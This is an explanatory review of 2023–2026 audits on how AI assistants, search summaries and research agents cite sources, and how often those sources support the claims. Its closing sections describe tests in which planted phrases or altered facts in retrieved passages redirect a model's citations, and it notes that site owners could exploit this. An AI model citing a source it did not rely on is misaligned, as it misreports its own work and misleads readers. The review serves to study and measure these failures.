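Checking that quoted words appear in the source would miss some errors. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the cited article named the right speaker. Gemini counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's leader, Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported the criticism. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

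Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its results can be compared over time. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. Problems with accuracy fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on that criterion. The comparison may understate the progress, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second. But the second round's organizers had to settle the questions further in advance, so fewer questions were about stories that were still developing. Assistants handle such stories badly, so the second round's questions were probably easier. The assistants most likely did improve, but by how much is unclear.

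Comparisons between broadcasters are even weaker. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67%, but each broadcaster graded only about 120 core answers, and some journalists may have been stricter than others.

### Same-day news in six languages

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on fresher stories. For 14 days in February 2026, the Stanford team collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's articles into 150 multiple-choice questions with five options, 2,100 in all. Each was about a specific detail, such as the time and place of a car crash. Six chatbots with web search answered every question, for a total of 12,600 answers.

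The chatbots answered 88.1% of questions correctly on average. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash may have gained slightly from answering questions it had written.

These scores measure how well the answer matched the article and don't cover whether the chatbot credited a source. The chatbots cited at least one web address in 85% to 98% of answers, and those that cited more often were not reliably more accurate. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude almost never did. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives 4.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini figures may be too low because many of its citations are redirect links that hide the final page from an automated count.

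The BBC figures are a poor basis for ranking how well chatbots credit original reporting, because the BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its articles without permission. A chatbot whose developer respects those restrictions has to rely on other outlets. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that Grok's high rate reflects looser crawling rather than better search.

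Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they often failed to find the Hindi article and used an English page on the same subject instead. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an English industry site that gave 10% to 12%.

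A checker would pass that last answer if the chatbot cited the English site, because it is faithful to its source. It counts as an error only because the question came from a different article, whose figure is not necessarily better. Cases like this, where a chatbot answered from a related source with different details, made up 33% of all errors. In another 39%, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough. Misreading the right article accounted for only 3%.

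Part of the Hindi gap may come from the test itself. The researchers sent all queries from servers in the United States, which may have favored English results. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, which chatbots handle less well in every language. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared stories on the same topic.

### Questions with a false premise

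People often misremember the news, so Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in each of a set of English questions. One article said that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked for the percentage according to the Heritage Foundation. The options included 53% and "Insufficient information to answer". A chatbot that chose 53% accepted the user's false attribution.

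On ordinary questions, the four chatbots in this test scored between 88% and 96%. On 100 altered questions each, they did much worse:

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

While reasoning, Claude and Gemini often spotted the false premise but still chose a wrong option. In a conversation they might have told the user about it, so the right-hand column probably understates how well they would do in use. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, which is harder to excuse. However, an AI model wrote the altered questions, and nobody knows how closely the errors in them resemble those that real users make.

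### Why the headline figures differ

| Audit | Task | What counted as failure | Products | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJR, February 2025 | Trace an excerpt to its article | Wrong article, publisher or link | Free and paid search tools | Over 60% |
| BBC, December 2024 | Answer a news question | A significant issue on any criterion | Mostly paid versions | 51% |
| BBC/EBU, May and June 2025 | Answer a news question | A significant issue on any criterion | Free versions | 45% |
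| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Choose one of five answers | The wrong choice | Developer versions with web search | 12% |

Most of the drop in the table comes from differences in the tasks and the grading rather than from rapid progress. An answer to one of the broadcasters' questions could contain a dozen claims and fail because of one missing source. The Stanford questions were multiple choice, and chatbots with web search switched off still got 51% to 61% of the English ones right, when random guessing would give 20%.

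The gap closes when the measures are more alike. On accuracy alone, the broadcasters found significant issues in 20% of answers. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated their test for one day without the answer options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, an error rate of about 30%. So the newer chatbots did worse on this measure, presumably because the questions were harder, since the time of a particular car crash is much harder to find than the name of the Pope. This doesn't show that chatbots got worse, but it does mean that the 45% and the 12% can't be treated as two points on one trend.

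All these audits are also getting old. The EBU wanted to continue its research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the figures from October 2025, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). It seems not to have published a third round, and the Tow Center does not appear to have repeated its test. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) covers 2,267 Canadian news stories, but web search was switched off, so it offers little evidence of how assistants credit pages they have just found. The fact-checking charity Full Fact has started its own series with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

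### The publishers' stake

Broadcasters have an interest in the outcome of their own audit. They compete with AI assistants for readers, and some are in legal disputes with AI companies. CBC/Radio-Canada, for example, is suing OpenAI over copyright. In the press release announcing the results, the EBU (2025) also says its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. And the journalists were judging how assistants had treated the broadcasters that employ them.

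Several design choices worked against this bias. The journalists did not know which assistant they were grading, and colleagues checked that clear evidence supported each significant issue. Lifting the crawler blocks made the assistants' task easier than it is in ordinary use, and they lost no points for using other outlets.

The results on sourcing and quotes deserve a fair amount of trust despite the stake, because anyone can confirm that a link is missing or that a quotation differs from the article. Judgments about context and tone leave more room for a journalist's own preferences. For instance, the Dutch broadcaster NOS/NPO objected when ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps" against climate change because readers might take the adjective for the broadcaster's opinion, but many readers would not consider that a fault.

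The conclusion that assistants are not yet a reliable way to get news also depends on what one compares them with. Neither the broadcasters nor the Stanford team graded people on the same questions, so it is unclear how an assistant compares with someone who spends two minutes reading search results.

### Named correctly, but still unknown

An assistant can name its source correctly without telling the reader who runs it. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, tested this before the American elections of November 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes the audit, which NewsGuard's analysts published in Politico Magazine. The analysts asked seven chatbots about election topics connected with 12 partisan sites that look like independent local news, six on each side. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site,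 and only one identified a cited site as partisan.

Two of the publications covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, runs The Alaska Navigator. A chatbot that names either publication has attributed its claim correctly, and the publication may well support the claim. But a voter who sees only the name has no reason to suspect a political sponsor.

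The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each is based on only 24 answers. The overall rate is also a poor guide to election questions in general, because NewsGuard built its prompts around these sites. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had published much more during the period.

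NewsGuard profits from concern about this problem, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. However, NPR, the American public radio network, found something similar in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited a different network of lookalike sites in 19 answers about close House races, roughly half of those NPR collected. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all of them about McCann.

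NPR could not find out who ran the sites, so a chatbot could not be expected to name the owner. But it could have avoided the sites or warned that their ownership was unknown. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products did not promote the same sites, so avoiding them seems feasible.

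## How often the sources cited by AI search and research tools support the claims

In the news audits, sourcing was one criterion among several. Other researchers have tested it separately, on subjects from sports to biomedicine, by comparing the answers of AI search engines and research agents with the pages they cite. Most of their estimates of the share of claims supported fall between 40% and 90%. These researchers tested different tools, but they also used different questions, and their graders read different amounts of each source.

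### Four search engines in 2023

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. The questions included past Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum and essay topics from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four human raters compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

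Under the raters' rules, every statement about the outside world needed a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", so a true sentence without a citation counted against the engine. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article from the researchers' own university, opens by claiming that 50% of responses lack supportive citations. That claim is much stronger than the finding, which concerns individual sentences, many of which may have had partial support.

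Engines with more precise citations got lower ratings for usefulness. The correlation was −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, but it appears to compare the four engines' averages, so it would rest on only four data points. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is copying, because an engine that copies sentences from a web page will cite them accurately whether or not they help the user, like the system described earlier that pasted in the top search result. Liu told Stanford HAI that readers should be most suspicious of the statements that look most convincing, but four engines from early 2023 are thin evidence for such a general rule.

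### Medicine and law

SourceCheckup tests whether the sources cited in medical answers support the statements in them. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that in these tests valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models with retrieval. Seo and colleagues cite medical research in which up to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. That figure counts whole responses, so the share of unsupported statements was probably much lower.

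The legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested three of these tools using a preregistered method. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4.

A legal research tool that linked only to real cases would still not be safe, because a correctly cited ruling may not establish the rule that the answer draws from it. A lawyer who only confirms that the case exists will miss this error. The test is from 2024, so its rates may not describe current products.

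### Reports by research agents

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested both research agents and ordinary AI search engines. Their software splits an answer into statements and builds two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the system lists. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it, according to an LLM judge. Comparing the grids distinguishes a statement that cites the wrong source from one that none of the listed sources supports.

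Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. For You.com's research agent, 74.6% of statements had no support in the listed sources, compared with 97.5% for Perplexity's.

The Perplexity figure is hard to believe. If at least 40% of its citations were accurate, the accurate ones must all belong to the 2.5% of statements that had support. This could happen if the agent cited nothing for most of its statements, but a measurement problem seems at least as likely. In a sample of 100 checks, the judge's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at only 0.62. The software also could not open about 15% of the web addresses.

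Onweller and colleagues published a larger comparison in May 2026. They had 14 models write research reports using the same instructions and a web search tool. They then graded every citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it confirmed the facts in the claim. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page confirms the claim |
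|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Onweller and colleagues class as frontier, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages confirmed only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who skims a linked page will usually find the right subject, but would have to read closely to notice that the page does not contain the date or number in the claim.

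The scores for confirmed claims may well be too low. A judge given only the start of a long page will reject claims that come from further down. Onweller and colleagues state the 5,000-character limit only for the relevance judge, but their pseudocode passes the same stored text to the fact-checking judge. They also required each page to confirm every fact in a claim by itself, which lowers the scores. They adjusted the fact-checking judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often it agreed with people.

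The number of questions is also uncertain. The paper describes a set of 130, but the share of questions for which a model produced a cited report is sometimes 83.3% or 96.7%, which is possible with 30 questions but not with 130. Each model was therefore probably tested on about 30. All the authors work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, which has less at stake in the ranking than the models' developers do.

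### The search-depth experiment

Research agents are supposed to improve on ordinary search by reading more. To test this, Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (steps such as running a search or opening a page). The table shows the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
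| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Almost all the links remained valid and relevant at every depth. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models find good pages but, because of information overload, mix up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to confirm. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the reports at each depth contain different claims.

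The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, and they may be very small. At two calls, GPT-5.4's result would fit 11 confirmed claims out of 14, and Opus 4.6's would fit four out of five. At 150 calls, Opus 4.6's would fit 11 out of 19. If the counts are this small, the 22-point drop for Opus 4.6 could easily be chance, but the real counts may be several times larger.

GPT-5.4's drop of 62 points is too large to dismiss in this way, although it might come from a handful of questions. Most of the drop occurred below 10 calls and above 100. Between 10 and 100 calls, which is probably closer to ordinary use, GPT-5.4 lost about nine points. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more searching makes citations more reliable, but it is weak evidence of how much less reliable it makes them.

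### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

Biomedical papers have identifiers that a program can look up, so it is easy to separate citations of nonexistent papers from citations of the wrong paper. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open-weight models access to ten biomedical databases and asked them unresolved research questions. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 identifiers in the models' answers were fabricated.

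In one answer, a model said that an mRNA vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a PubMed number. The number belongs to an eye disease study that never mentions a vaccine. Jeong calls this a wrong-paper citation and had two LLM judges estimate how common it is.

| Model | Real citations | Wrong paper, judged by GLM-5.1 | Wrong paper, judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
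|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

GLM-5.1 rated its own citations the worst of the three, so bias toward its own answers doesn't seem to be a problem here. But its rate comes from only 97 citations, so it is much less certain than the others.

The judges read only titles and abstracts, which leave out most of a paper's details. This seems to matter little for the wrong-paper rate, which was 16.1% when a judge read the full text of 149 papers. It matters more that people who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the judges did, so the true rate could be below 10%. These people were not medical experts, and their agreement with the judges was weak, with a kappa of 0.29 or 0.51 compared with 0.76 between the two judges. However, the GLM judge found full support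 for only 37.4% of citations and partial support for another 46.7%, so many citations that were not labeled wrong-paper would still fail a strict test.

The low rate of fabricated identifiers probably misses some made-up references, which are counted instead as citations of the wrong paper. PubMed numbers its records more or less in sequence, so almost any number of the right size belongs to some paper. Unlike a made-up title, a guessed PubMed number will therefore usually lead to a real but unrelated paper. The model may have guessed the number in the vaccine answer, where its text named the right trial and gave roughly the right efficacy.

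Wrong citations can also get into the tests themselves. Jeong had a language model write reference answers to help draft the grading criteria. Nearly all the PubMed numbers in those answers were real, but LLM judges checked about 360 of the citations and rated about 74% as not supporting the claims they were attached to. Jeong therefore did not use the citations for grading.

### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

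AI Overviews are the summaries Google places above its search results. More than two billion people see them, many without having chosen to use AI. Three audits from 2026 give very different estimates of how often the cited sources support the summaries.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis for the *New York Times* by Oumi, a company that builds checkers. The analysis used SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April, about half of them on sports, and received 7,583 overviews. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected overviews for 3,611 health questions in September.

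| Audit | Questions | Where the support had to be | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Short factual questions | In the passages that Google's links point to | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Anywhere on any page cited in the overview | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, often long | On a page cited for that statement | 57% |

Webb's standard probably lowers the result. Many of Google's links point to a specific passage, and Oumi checked claims only against those passages, even if the missing detail appeared elsewhere on the page. In the clinical test of quotations, the rest of the guideline often contained the missing detail. Webb assumes that Google's model receives only the linked passages, but acknowledges that it may receive more.

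Xu and colleagues used a more generous standard. They compared each claim with the full text of every page cited in the overview, so a claim could count as supported even if the page linked beside it did not support it. Of the 98,020 claims they checked, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% were about points on which the cited pages disagreed.

Even the 11% total may be too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect social media posts or videos, which many overviews cite. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5%. Some other failures come from pages that change constantly. An overview may have given the correct temperature for a city, but the weather page showed a different one by the time the researchers saved it.

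Agnoli and colleagues used an open checker, which rated 47.1% of statements with citations as supported. The checker was stricter than their human coders, so they raised the estimate to 56.7% after comparing its verdicts with human ones on 100 statements. Because that sample is small, the range of uncertainty is wide, from 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

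This result is much lower than that of Xu and colleagues, and the stricter standard and different checker probably account for much of the gap. The subject of the questions doesn't explain it, because health had the highest rate of support of any subject in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 94.8%, although they collected only 74 health overviews. The length of the questions explains little, because Agnoli and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions of 44 words or fewer. A short medical question can still be harder than a trending search, which might explain some of the gap.

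For popular searches, the best estimate is that the cited pages provide no basis for about one claim in ten, or somewhat fewer. The link beside a claim probably fails to support it more often than that. Whole overviews do worse than single claims on either measure. Xu and colleagues found that every claim was fully supported in 41.9% of overviews, and by Webb's stricter measure, 39% were both correct and fully supported.

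Citation support is also a poor guide to medical quality. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between those grades and the share of supported statements. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

### Supported claims from unsuitable sources

A page can fully support a claim and still be a bad source for it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo and colleagues graded the quality of sources separately from whether they supported the claims, using 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. The models answered questions from 28 forums on subjects where expertise matters and companies have something to sell, such as medicine, law and personal finance.

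A grid of ten subject areas and six types of source, such as official institutions, research papers and blogs, gives each combination a suitability score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure. A personal blog can be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Panels of ten specialists in each area rated the combinations independently and largely agreed with the grid. The grid is still crude because it ignores who wrote the source, so a blog by a leading cardiologist gets the same score as a blog by someone selling supplements.

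By this measure, 27.1% of citations were to an unsuitable type of source, and 30.6% failed a separate test of fidelity, mostly because the cited page did not contain the claim at all. About 51% of citations failed at least one of the two tests, a figure calculated from the published shares. A study that checked only whether sources supported the claims would have missed roughly two fifths of these failures.

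The models that did well on one test often did badly on the other:

- **Claude Haiku** misrepresented its source in only 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. Almost a third were blogs or social media.
- **GPT-5** cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time and relied heavily on official institutions, but 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity.

Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that none of the ten models avoids. Models from the same company had similar results, however, and differences between companies explain 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. The study is therefore closer to a comparison of five companies, which is weaker evidence for a general trade-off than ten independent models would be. Across all the data, about 6.6% of citations failed both tests, compared with the 8.3% expected if the two failures were unrelated, so choosing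 a suitable source doesn't seem to force a model to misrepresent it.

The similarity within each company suggests that its search system largely determines which sources a model cites. The model has more influence over how faithfully it uses them. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, failed on fidelity in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for the company's standard model. The two models' sources were almost equally suitable.

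Readers cannot see these differences in the answer itself. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation was faithful. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations were unfaithful.

Studies of AI Overviews disagree about whether their sources are worse than those in ordinary search results, partly because the studies use different sets of results for comparison. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites were more credible on average than the whole first page of results, half of which led to social media and similar sites, but slightly less credible than the top three results. Agnoli and colleagues compared health overviews with the top five results and also found that the overviews had slightly weaker sources,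 with more commercial health sites and fewer government and academic ones. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, also report that ordinary Google search is more likely to return government and educational sites.

People mostly read the top few search results, so AI Overviews probably give the typical user slightly lower-quality sources. A newer concern is that AI may have written the sources. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* that, for searches about health, money and similar matters, AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for search rank.

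### What has improved since 2023

Nonexistent sources are a smaller problem than in 2023, mainly because most assistants can now search the web. GPT-3.5 invented more than half of its references in the 2023 study described earlier, while at least 94% of the links from the frontier models in the May 2026 test worked. However, GPT-3.5 was writing from memory and the frontier models had just run a search, and models without search still invent many references.

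It is much less clear that cited pages support more of what the tools write. The 57% for health overviews cannot be compared directly with the 51.5% from 2023, because Liu and colleagues also counted uncited sentences as failures. About a fifth of all statements in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues were uncited factual claims, and counting those as failures too lowers the supported share to about 40%. The health questions may have been harder than the 2023 questions, so the lower figure is not good evidence of a decline, but it does not suggest progress either.

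Tests that ask successive versions of a product the same questions are more informative, and their results are mixed. Webb compared Google's AI Overviews for 158 questions before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Google says the study has "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The second figure could also have fallen because Google changed which passages it links to, even if the text was just as accurate.

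In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, the share of confirmed claims rose from 52% to 59% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but fell from 77% to 54% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and from 59% to 48% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If each model answered only about 30 questions, the smaller changes may be noise. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. The most direct way to measure progress would be to ask current search engines the 1,450 questions from 2023 and have people grade the answers under the original rules.

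## Whether the model used the source it cites

Support scores can't detect post-rationalization, because a passage the model attached after writing a claim may still support it. Wallat and colleagues named the problem and designed the first test for it.

Some systems post-rationalize by design, because they write the answer first and then search for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to read the passages first and cite them within its answer. They gave it real user questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. A bare phrase doesn't support any claim, so a model that now cites the altered passage for it is presumably just matching words.

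Command R+ repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

### Four planted words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and added a comparison that the original lacked. Their version has three steps:

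1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
3. The model answers again under the same instructions. The program finds the sentence that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

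In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him, which states the fact. Another of the five passages it was given was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of this summary. The model then gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

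A model might also cite the altered passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which it cites the same passage without them:

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

The main version of the test alters a passage that the search returned but the original answer did not cite. Removing the four words restores the original input exactly. Because the model always picks the most likely next word, it then repeats its original answer and citation. The second term is therefore zero, and the raw rate equals the effect.

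Subtracting the rate without planted words matters much more when the program plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If a citation of this passage anywhere in the answer counts, the raw rate is between 79% and 90% on the four sets of questions. The rate is this high because the test selects passages that the model already cited, so it is not evidence of rampant post-rationalization. Without planted words, the rate is 100%. On one set, the model cited the passage in 69 of 69 cases before planting and in 58 of 69 afterwards, an effect of −16 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the effect was between 11 and 20 points.

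This artefact does not obviously explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for similar passages, because they checked whether the model cited the passage for the chosen phrase.

### Results for Qwen and three search agents

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, some steps of the search. None of the three agents was rewarded for good citations, although developers can reward those too. The table gives the share of citations that moved to the altered passage in the main version of the test.

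| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The rates for Qwen are far below the 57% for Command R+, but Command R+ can attach several passages to one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original, whereas Qwen had to choose one. The rates also vary a lot between sets of questions. Khan and Bhuyan do not know whether the low rate on RAGTruth comes from its web text or its longer answers.

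None of the agents was clearly better than the model it came from, and R-Search was worse on RAGTruth by 3.0 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The study would probably have detected a shift of about seven points, but that is half of Qwen's rate on Natural Questions, so training could have prevented a quarter of these moves without producing a detectable change.

The agents had also been trained to run their own searches, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, while the original model declined 37%. The results are good evidence that rewarding correct answers does not greatly improve citations in this setting, but weaker evidence of how the agents cite when they can search.

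### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions. Across all three sets, the rate is closer to one in eight. The bigger problem is calling these citations "unfaithful", because the test does not measure whether the model used a passage.

Planting words in a passage also changes the evidence, because the passage now contains part of the claim. The model had instructions to answer only from the passages, and Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered one could count as obeying them. They have not checked by hand how often this reading fits. In the Ledger case, a generous reader might even take the added words as the start of a sentence about the Joker, who appears in the cartoon. The altered passage is still a poor citation when another passage states the fact outright.

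A moved citation is also little evidence of whether the original one was post-rationalized. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him the first time, even though it preferred another passage once the input had changed. A citation that stays put does not show that the model relied on the source, either. A model could answer every question from memory and then carefully pick the passage that best supports each answer. Planted words would not move its citations, yet all of them would be post-rationalized. The model's true rate of post-rationalization could therefore be higher or lower than the rates in the table.

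The test does show that four copied words are sometimes enough to make the model cite a different passage from the one it chose without them. This is a fault even if a citation only needs to support the claim, because the cartoon contains no real evidence for it. The result also suggests that website owners could attract citations by including phrases a model is likely to write.

Khan and Bhuyan did not test the effect of adding four unrelated words to the same passages, so any edit might have caused some of the moves. This effect is probably small, because when they replaced a passage with one from a different question and planted nothing, the models cited the replacement in only 17 of 7,625 cases. But those replacements were irrelevant, and the models might cite a relevant passage more readily.

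### Changing the fact instead of the wording

Changing a fact in the passages is a more direct test of reliance. Wallat and colleagues had suggested this test, reasoning that if the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model should change its answer or draw on something else. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. A model must have used the passages if it repeats the new number, and its memory if it repeats the old one.

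Qwen2.5-7B was given passages in which the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* had been changed from 1977 to 1952. It still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. When the date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, the model gave that year.

Across five sizes of Qwen, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). The share was 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the model family matters as well as size. The four larger Qwen models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers.

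These rates depend on how implausible the new date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the small changes give the better estimate. The largest Qwen model often repeated the altered date but questioned it. For example, it reported that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, then added that this "could be an error in the provided information".

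The test is also easy to get wrong. In their first version, Abbas and colleagues did not edit the passages' titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 in the title seemed to be using its memory. Editing the titles and excluding questions that contained the number cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Even the corrected test creates a conflict between memory and source that is unusual in ordinary use. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those. So a model that knows an answer does not necessarily ignore the source. *MemoReason* (2026) reports a similar result. Models reasoned less well about documents with invented names than about familiar ones, but when they failed, they rarely just reproduced the answer they remembered.

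When memory and source agree, both may contribute, and the question of which one produced the answer may have no clear reply.

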